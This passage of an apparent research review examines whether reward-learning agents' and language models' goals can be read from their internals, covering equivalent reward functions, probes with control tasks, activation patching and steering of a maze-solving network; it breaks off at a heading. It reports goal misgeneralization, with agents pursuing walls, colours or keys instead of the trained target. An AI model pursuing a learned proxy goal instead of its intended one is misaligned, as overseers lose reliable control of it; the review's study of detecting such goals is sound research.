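The advantages also fit a third description. Shaping R₁ with its own values as the potential (Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10) gives a new reward, R₅, which is 0 for each step right, −0.9 for walking into the wall and −1.9 for stepping back from B. These rewards equal the advantages in the table, so an agent that looked only at the immediate reward of each move would behave perfectly. We could therefore describe a network that stores these four numbers as a far-sighted agent that wants to reach G or as a short-sighted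 one that dislikes wrong moves.

How strongly a reading of values supports one objective over another depends on what share of networks compute values. Say 60% of networks compute values in a form we can read, and the rest give a meaningless reading that puts B above A half the time. Then we would find B above A in 80% of R₁ networks and 20% of R₂ networks, a ratio of 4 in favor of R₁. If only 10% of networks compute values, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the ratio is about 1.2. Nobody knows the true percentage for trained agents, so even a clear reading has uncertain weight.

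### When a value output shows only the training signal

Some agents, like the mouse, have a critic that estimates value and an actor that learns to choose the moves the critic rates highly. The critic's output seems like the ideal place to look for the agent's objective.

Suppose researchers plant R₂ by training such an agent on it. The critic learns to output about 9 at A and 6 at B because training penalizes it for any other answer. The actor, however, may have learned only the advantages, or a habit of moving right. A reading of 6 at B shows that R₂ was the training reward, which the researchers already knew. The reading would be the same whatever the actor pursued, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the actor's objective. Deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the agent moves.

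Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's actor did not pursue the states its critic valued most. In the coin game, the critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. They then made the wall permeable. An actor seeking the critic's highest values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, the actor kept going right through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

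The critic had therefore learned to favor the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and the training reward was for the coin. Anyone who took the critic's output as the agent's objective would have confidently made a wrong prediction. A number inside the network is evidence about what the agent pursues only if it affects the agent's choice of moves, which a researcher can check by changing the number and seeing whether the moves change.

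### Predicting new behavior and choosing between equivalent objectives

The permeable wall also shows why the purpose of the internal evidence matters. One use is to predict untested behavior. "Reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" agree on the training levels but disagree elsewhere, so a prediction based on the internals can turn out wrong, as it would have here. Checking such predictions across many networks would show how far to trust a linking assumption. For example, a researcher could use the internals of a hundred mice to predict which ones seek cheese, then move the cheese and see whether the predictions hold.

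This use makes internal and behavioral evidence harder to separate, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should welcome that. It criticizes the common view that interpretability studies "inner" workings separately from behavior, and recommends looking for behavioral signatures of particular algorithms, especially in unusual cases where a system breaks down. An internal finding can suggest which unusual case to try. If a mouse's network has activations that respond to the upper right corner, an obvious next test is a maze without that corner.

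The other use is to choose between objectives such as R₁ and R₂, which no behavior of the intact network can separate. We can't validate a linking assumption for these by checking whether it predicts moves, because both objectives predict the same ones. Success on cheese and corners would lend it some support, but the extrapolation is large. Activations that respond to cheese are evidence about what an agent goes toward, while favoring R₁ over R₂ would require evidence about how the network counts reward along the way. One way to test the assumption directly is to build networks that behave alike but differ inside in a known way.

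### One goal, many mechanisms

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, makes the best-developed case against reading goals from internals. Part of the case rests on *multiple realizability*, the idea that very different mechanisms can implement the same mental or functional state. Two mice might both seek cheese using different computations, and a single mouse might contain several algorithms for it. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one network could then fail on another.

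Rajcic and Søgaard also draw on biology to question whether a goal must be represented at all. In 2024, El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the brains of real mice and found cells that track progress through a task, such as being halfway to the next goal, whatever the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that an animal can reliably reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If artificial networks work this way, that undermines any linking assumption of the form "a cheese-seeking network contains something that stands for cheese as the goal".

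Multiple realizability doesn't by itself make the likelihood ratio equal to 1. Suppose there are a thousand equally common designs for a cheese-seeking network and a thousand for a corner-seeking one. Any particular design is then improbable under either objective, but finding one that only cheese-seeking networks use would still show that the network seeks cheese. A design found in both kinds of network wouldn't favor either objective, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two sets of designs overlap. Having many designs does make them hard to list, which is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants one probe that works on all networks. It is less of a problem for someone who analyzes a single network to work out what it computes.

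### Trying to read a goal from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard support their argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of points drawn from Gaussian distributions, but the clouds' centers and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to give statistical support, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, and that most pairs of goals can be realized in so many ways that they become indistinguishable.

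The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks called for different answers on some inputs, networks that had learned them would have to differ in their weights. The classifier's failure to find that difference shows a limitation of the classifier.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and one task requires a positive product while another requires a negative one. The weight pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. On a graph, each task's solutions sit in opposite corners, so no straight line separates one task's solutions from the other's. A linear classifier trained on the raw weights will therefore get at least one of these four networks wrong, even though feeding in the number 1 and checking whether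 the output is 6 or −6 shows which task a network solves. A non-linear classifier could learn the rule here, but in networks with many units, the number of equivalent arrangements grows quickly, and so does the number of examples a classifier may need.

Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, which *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) describes as a central challenge in predicting a network's properties from its weights. Its solution is to feed the network chosen inputs and read the outputs and hidden activations. The paper proves that for a network with q parameters built from smooth functions, the outputs on 2q + 1 inputs are almost always enough to determine the function completely. With the hidden activations as well, a standard feed-forward network needs only slightly more inputs than the width of its widest layer, under some further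 conditions. Probes, patching and circuit analysis also work with activations, so a failure on raw weights is little evidence against them.

Raw weights can also be informative. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) reports a similar experiment with the opposite result. Volunteers' computers trained thousands of small recurrent networks, each to imitate one of five simple machines that turned sequences of input signals into output signals. Untuned, off-the-shelf classifiers, given each network's 4,364 weights as one long list, identified the right machine 87% to 100% of the time. With 100 randomly generated machines to choose from, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

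Clemens's second experiment comes closer to the problem of equivalent objectives. For each of the five machines, he trained another set of networks with a hidden change that inverted the next three outputs after one particular sequence of three commands. The altered and unaltered networks should behave alike on all inputs that lack this sequence. Using only the weights, the best classifier told them apart at least 99% of the time for three of the machines, 71% of the time for the fourth, and 55% of the time, close to chance, for the fifth.

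Those classifiers may have detected traces of the training data rather than the hidden change, because networks that imitated the same machine learned from copies of the same data. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings and found that classifiers could recover many of those settings from the weights. The easiest to recover was the method for choosing the starting weights, which is not part of a network's objective. A classifier that identifies the objective a network was trained on might likewise be detecting other details of how it was trained.

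These experiments also don't involve an agent. Sorting points into two clouds requires no sequence of actions and has no outcome to steer toward, so it is hard to call it a goal. All the experiments compare networks that behave differently on at least some inputs. Neither a perfect score nor a score at chance shows whether internals can separate R₁ from R₂.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

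Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is based on *externalism*, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the head. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that its goal is to find cheese, and that the part of the goal about cheese isn't inside the mouse.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where the line blocked the way. The network had apparently picked up on the color. In this case, the description that leaves out the surroundings is more useful, because "seeks something yellow" predicts the choice of the gem and "seeks the yellow line" doesn't.

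This fits one of the replies to externalism that the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He starts from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and an internally identical duplicate on that planet would mean different things by "water". Chalmers argues that interpreters can often make do with *narrow content*, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. For example, they can say "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". They can also include facts about the environment in their evidence.

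Externalism sets one limit on what internal evidence can show. On an externalist view, two identical networks would have different goals if one was trained to reach cheese and the other to reach yellow wax that looks the same. Their internals are the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1. They also behave the same way, so we could tell them apart only by their training history.

### Whether there is anything to find

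These arguments reflect a disagreement about what it means to have a goal. On *interpretationist* accounts, having a goal means behaving in ways that an observer can usefully explain and predict by attributing that goal. Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behavior the "intentional stance". Rajcic and Søgaard follow him, and add that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. On this view, a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system rather than uncovering a hidden property. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behavior arises in realistic simulations, though they accept that measures of it may still be useful in practice.

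If that is right, asking whether the agent in the corridor has R₁ or R₂ is pointless. Both would be correct because both predict every move, and there would be no further fact to which we could assign odds using Bayes' rule.

Representational accounts hold that a system's goals depend partly on its internal states. Chalmers traces the contrast with behavioral accounts to a 1970s exchange between the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone. Lewis posed the same problem but gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers proposes a version for artificial networks, in which the interpreter uses the weights, activations, inputs, outputs, history and relevant facts about the environment to work out what the network takes to be true and what it aims at. To avoid the question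 of whether machines have minds, he allows for goals in a minimal sense that even a thermostat can have.

Ngo and colleagues also take a representational view. They count explicit reward models as internally represented goals, along with learned representations that play the same role implicitly. It is hard to say when a representation plays that role, but Chalmers describes two principles that most theories of representation draw on. According to the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behavior it drives.

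The information principle doesn't favor R₁ or R₂. The values under the two rewards differ only by Φ(s), which depends only on the agent's square. If a network's activations show which square the agent is on, they carry enough information to work out both sets of values. A researcher could train a perfectly accurate probe to read 9 and 6 from a network that pursues R₁. To favor one reward, the researcher has to show that the network itself adds and compares that reward's numbers. That is a claim about how the network uses information, and Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave a good deal undetermined.

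A system can also represent something without wanting it. Chalmers points out that a system might represent an outcome such as a war because it believes the war has happened or because it aims to bring it about. Activations that track the cheese's position are usually more like a belief about where the cheese is. Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals, because training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers know where the cheese is in each picture, but they don't know what the network's goal is unless they planted it.

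Representational accounts also consider behavior. Chalmers thinks it may be part of the meaning of "desire" that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. Chalmers also concedes that there is no complete theory yet of what gives internal states their content. Until there is, every linking assumption depends on an unfinished theory, and two careful researchers could assign different likelihoods to the same circuit.

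### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to state the disagreement without first taking a side. They borrow the distinction in linguistics between *syntax*, the form of an expression, and *semantics*, its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho suggest that a reward function is the syntax of a goal. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference among policies that the whole reward function produces.

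In these terms, potential shaping changes a goal's form but not its meaning. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims each day to beat the previous day's time. With only that addition, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and then improving again. To keep the original goal intact, the runner must also dislike getting slower. R₂ likewise needs its penalty of 4 for stepping from B to A, because without it the agent could collect 3.6 for entering B again and again.

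Abel and Ho emphasize that forms of a goal with the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to compute with. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" mean nearly the same thing, but the first is a better starting point for planning because it's easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Someone who cares only about a goal's meaning can still treat R₁ and R₂ as one objective.

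The corridor has a difference of this kind. Suppose an agent compares only the immediate rewards of its next move. Under R₁, it sees 0 for either move at A and has no reason to go right. Under R₂, it sees 3.6 for stepping right and 0 for walking into the wall, so it goes right. At B, it sees 6 for going right and −4 for going left, so it goes right again. R₁ and R₂ are equivalent only for agents that take later rewards into account. Finding that a network compares rewards only one step ahead and still walks reliably from A to G would therefore be strong evidence against R₁.

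The difference could also matter to someone who plans to modify the network. If an engineer cut a far-sighted planner's lookahead to one step, an agent with R₂ would still walk to G, but an agent with R₁ would fail to settle on an action at A. Improving an agent can matter too. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planner's reward model is wrong, better predictions of its actions' consequences could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Both cases assume that the network keeps its rewards separate from its predictions. A network that stores only advantages has no lookahead to shorten, so this kind of edit would not help us choose between R₁ and R₂.

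## Reading goals and plans with probes

Probes are the easiest way to find out what a network's activations contain, and researchers have used them to look for maps, plans and goals. A probe can score well for reasons largely unrelated to an agent's goals, so the details of these studies matter.

### How a probe study works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the mouse's network keeps track of the cheese. She chooses a property that has a definite answer for every input, such as the column of the maze that holds the cheese. She generates several thousand mazes, records the right column for each, runs the network on them and saves its activations at one layer. Each maze now supplies a list of numbers h and a label y. The simplest probe is linear. It scores each possible column with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and a function called softmax turns the scores into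 probabilities:

P(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b until the correct columns get high probabilities, and does not change the network being probed. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a more powerful probe, a small neural network that can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The researcher tests the probe on mazes she held back from training, because a probe with thousands of weights may memorize its training examples.

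A probe accuracy of 90% on those mazes means little by itself. If 85% of the mazes have cheese in the last column, a probe that always predicts "last column" scores 85%. Another useful comparison is a probe trained on an untrained network, since even random weights preserve much of the information in the image.

A harder problem is that the probe may compute the plan itself. The picture of a maze already determines the shortest route to the cheese, so a powerful probe could learn to solve mazes from a layer that only passes the picture along. Its answers would then look like plans made by the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

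### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a *control task*, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task but random labels. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have recognized each word and memorized its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

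| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorizing words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognize.

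A control task detects only the shortcut that researchers design it to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore assigns each position a random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Results on random labels can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe tested. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

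### Early attempts to detect objectives

In 2023, researchers proposed detecting an agent's objective by scanning its network for the information its actions depend on. They tested this on networks from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. A mouse that seeks cheese has to use the cheese's location, so they expected to find that location in the middle and later layers, where the network probably selects a move. In those layers, probes located the cheese better in a network that sought cheese than in one that sought the corner or in an untrained one.

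The method had two acknowledged limits. It couldn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, since both require representing the cheese's location. It also couldn't detect the corner objective, because the corner's location was readable in every network tested. A network that always heads for the same place may not need to represent that place as a target.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, asked whether a system pursues any goal, without trying to identify which. Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy π. One draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the other draws a policy at random:

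G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If both methods supply the same number of policies and a classifier gives a probability p that a policy π came from a reward, then the goal-directedness of π is G = p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 therefore has a goal-directedness of 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere and so favor policies that look further ahead.

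To apply the idea to a language model, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token of each text, and others from a single random token, which they treated as the counterpart of a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. When tested on copies trained on a different set of math problems, the classifier ranked them in the expected order, with copies that had learned from ten tokens per text between the other two kinds.

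But the labels record only how the researchers trained each copy, and nothing establishes that learning from one token makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have detected features of the fine-tuning process and that they lack a good ground truth. A related classifier did poorly in one of their tests, which used a game where an agent drives a taxi. When they altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the goal-directedness ratings hardly changed. The classifier seemed to respond to how often a policy stayed in the same state. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that it is difficult to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes.

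### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied a single agent in much more detail, in work published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, received each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It chose one move at a time, and the prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from empty rooms to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and density, they used ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each. Because the text showed the whole grid, they could compute the best moves and check the model's choices against them.

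On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

Keys did affect the model's behavior, even when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate on these grids was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

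On grids without keys, "reach the goal" and "reach the goal and pick up keys on the way" are behaviorally equivalent. These tests found some evidence for the second objective by adding a key to the grid, which is a behavioral method. The study didn't examine whether activations on grids without keys could have predicted the attraction to keys.

#### Decoding a map

To see what the model represented, the researchers saved activations at three layers, from the last tokens before the model began to reason and the last tokens after it finished. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and the probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding beyond the grid's edge. They repeated this for every square to produce what they call a cognitive map.

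On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and an MLP 75.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but their linear probe was at a disadvantage whatever the encoding. Its score for "goal" is a weighted sum of the activations and the square's two coordinates, so the activations add the same amount to the score of every square. Even if one activation held the goal's column, the linear probe couldn't check whether a square was in that column, but an MLP could. When the researchers probed for the distance between the agent and the goal, which doesn't require coordinates, the linear probe did nearly as well as the MLP. Before reasoning, its average error was 3.40 steps, against 3.16 for the MLP.

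The study reports no control task for the map probes, so we also can't tell how much of the 75.7% depended on the MLP's own capacity.

The MLP found 83% to 99% of goal squares (its *recall*), depending on grid size. Its *precision*, the share of squares labeled "goal" that were the goal, was low because it also gave that label to neighboring squares. The researchers interpret this blur as a coarse representation in the model, but some of it may come from how they trained the probe. They repeated examples of rare classes until all classes were equally common, which makes a probe more likely to label a square "goal". In a grid with 60 open squares and one goal, a well-calibrated probe trained this way would label a square "goal" even if the activations implied only a 5% chance that it was. But the map was imprecise even without this effect. The square the probe rated most likely to be the goal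 was often wrong, though on average it was less than two steps from the true one.

#### Comparing moves with the map

The researchers used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given how it represented the grid. At each step, they took the most probable positions of the agent and the goal, worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and checked whether the model had made one of them. On average, it had done so 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid and don't show a lack of goal-directedness.

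That is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. The model's moves were optimal on the true grid about 87% of the time, so the true grid explained its behavior better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were optimal on the true grid, depending on grid size. There, the model apparently had better information than the probe recovered. A mistaken move can also match a mistaken map by chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal in open space. The 57.9% needs a comparison with maps whose errors are unrelated to the model's.

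The researchers got a better fit when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They suggest that the model plans under uncertainty. Part of the improvement is probably automatic, because more moves count as optimal when there are more candidates.

#### Decoding a plan

The researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from the same activations. It predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. The best version predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% from activations before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. From them, the probe got the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Map accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The researchers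 explain these results as a shift in the activations during reasoning, away from the layout and longer plans and toward the next move.

Random guessing is a very weak baseline for routes, since an agent often keeps going in the same direction. If each move repeated the one before it 70% of the time, a probe that picked a direction at random and predicted five moves in that direction would be right 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The researchers argue that the probe wasn't solving the grids itself, because larger probes didn't consistently do better. But they trained the probes on only 3,000 runs, so the larger ones may have been held back by overfitting.

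*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows the value of a stronger baseline. Sion probed a language model's activations for options it could have chosen but didn't. The probe got both cases right in 2% of 293 test pairs, while a baseline using only the prompt text and the model's observed choice did so in 19.5%. Sion also found that a probe could identify an unchosen option by detecting the chosen one and eliminating it. A probe for plans should therefore have to outperform both predictions from the prompt and predictions from the next move alone.

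### Information present and information used

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's moves. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and patched activations from one grid into the run on the other. Patching a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens of the grid or the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the best move was the same in both grids, patching didn't change the model's move.

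The all-layer result is weak evidence about where the model stores its map. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as editing the prompt, and replacing every layer at the token before the answer overwrites the finished decision. In the single-layer test, changing the activations the probe could read wasn't enough to change the move. The model may have spread the information over many layers, as the researchers suggest, or the readable copy may have played no part in the decision.

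Other experiments have found that probes can read information that the model does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this and the reverse in image-recognition networks that counted objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but patching those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little.

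A direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe has found is to remove that information and see whether performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the first study to do this, in 2021, found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task. The removal has to eliminate all of the targeted information and leave everything else intact, which is hard to guarantee.

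In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing that a model uses the information they read from it. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of steps to program and found an encoding of the next step in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Three tokens before the model began to write a step, the researchers could read a correct description of it from these heads about 90% of the time. When they transplanted the same outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. The encoding therefore specified the operation but not the tokens used to write it.

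As it wrote, the model kept returning to the list in the prompt rather than carrying this sub-goal forward. When the researchers changed what a broader set of 250 heads read there, the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time. Preventing the original 122 heads from reading the instructions did little harm, because other heads compensated. A failed intervention at one place, like Arghal and colleagues' single-layer patches, is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

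Even if GPT-OSS-20B clearly used its map, we couldn't conclude that it wanted to reach the goal square, given Chalmers's distinction between belief and desire. Researchers have similarly disputed whether parts of the mouse's network that track the cheese represent a belief or a motivation. Probes have also found planned moves in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but the same plan can serve more than one objective.

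The grid-world study supports only the conclusion that the model's activations contain approximate information about the layout and the model's upcoming moves. It did not compare objectives that predict the same moves, such as a reward for reaching the goal and a shaped version of that reward.

### When the labels coincide

Returning to the mouse, suppose a researcher trains a probe on mazes where the cheese is always in the upper right corner. She labels each maze with the column of the cheese. Someone else labels the same mazes with the column of the corner. The two sets of labels are identical, so every possible probe has the same error on both:

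if y_cheese = y_corner for every training maze, then error_cheese(w) = error_corner(w) for all weights w

Training will produce the same probe in both cases, and only the researchers' description of it will differ. Testing on held-out mazes doesn't help if they also have cheese in the corner.

Suppose one layer contains two numbers, c for the cheese's column and k for the corner's, and the probe predicts w₁c + w₂k. In mazes where c = k, any weights that add up to 1 predict the column perfectly. In a maze with the cheese in column 3 and the corner in column 11, weights of 1 and 0 give column 3, and weights of 0 and 1 give column 11. A training method that favors small weights would produce 0.5 and 0.5, which gives column 7, where there is neither cheese nor corner. If the layer stored the corner's column at three times the scale, the same method would produce 0.1c + 0.9k, or column 10.2. The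 probe's prediction therefore depends on the scale of the stored numbers, regardless of which one the mouse uses to choose its moves.

To address this sensitivity to scale, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes rescaling the activations and removing correlations between them before training a probe, which reduces the probe's reliance on misleading features. But if c and k are equal in every training maze, no rescaling can show which one the label refers to. *Probing the Probes* (2025) proposes detecting the problem by training a second probe on the suspected misleading feature and comparing it with the first. This method also requires examples in which the feature appears without the property of interest.

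The remedy is to collect probe data from mazes with cheese in many places. The correlation doesn't have to disappear. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently when the pairwise correlation between them in the training data was at most 0.5, and got worse above that. Sion's work suggests a clean test using pairs of mazes that differ only in the position of the cheese. A probe that reads only the corner must give the same answer for both mazes, so it can be right about the cheese in at most one. If a probe is right in clearly more than half of such mazes, the activations must contain information about the cheese itself.

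That still wouldn't show that the mouse uses the information or seeks cheese. And once the researcher has mazes with the cheese away from the corner, the two objectives no longer predict the same behavior, so she could let the mouse run and see where it goes. The probe is more useful when a test run would be costly or dangerous.

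## Changing goals with steering vectors and activation edits

To find out which of a network's activations affect the agent's next move, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the agent does. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer the mouse. Several later studies build on their work.

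Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For network n, it was always in the top-right n × n area of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture of the maze.

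### The mouse at a fork

The mazes have no loops, so one shortest path leads to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues call the square where these paths split a *decision square*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes what it had learned.

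A regression on three distances predicted 82.4% of the outcomes in held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner or farther from the decision square, measured either along the path or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one.

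The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximizes discounted reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. But the evidence for this effect is limited. Accuracy falls only to 81.7% without straight-line distance, about the same as without path length, but to 75.9% without the distance between cheese and corner. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

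### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found eleven channels in which the positive activations moved with it.

They then replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should matter only when the other maze has its cheese somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the other maze's cheese was elsewhere, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

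The 11% shows that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. A comparison with randomly chosen channels points the same way. For this one, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
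| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese-tracking channels carried only information about the cheese's location, the 0.88% figure would be zero. Still, the location makes a difference only for these channels. Mini and colleagues point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The test at decision squares avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese.

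### Moving the target with one activation

Mini and colleagues then wrote a location into the network by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, sometimes ignoring real cheese.

To measure this, they took the direct path to a target t steps away and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

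P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These are probabilities per move, not success rates. If a target is ten steps away and each correct move has a probability of 0.647, the mouse walks straight there only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). At 0.695, it does so 2.6% of the time. The mouse may still arrive after wasted moves, but this measure doesn't count that.

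The edits raised the probabilities at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the top right, but targets far from that route remained hard to reach. One of the researchers guessed that retargeting succeeded about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, in the discussion of the team's first account of the work, a March 2023 post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the eleven channels don't cover.

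### Steering vectors for cheese and corner

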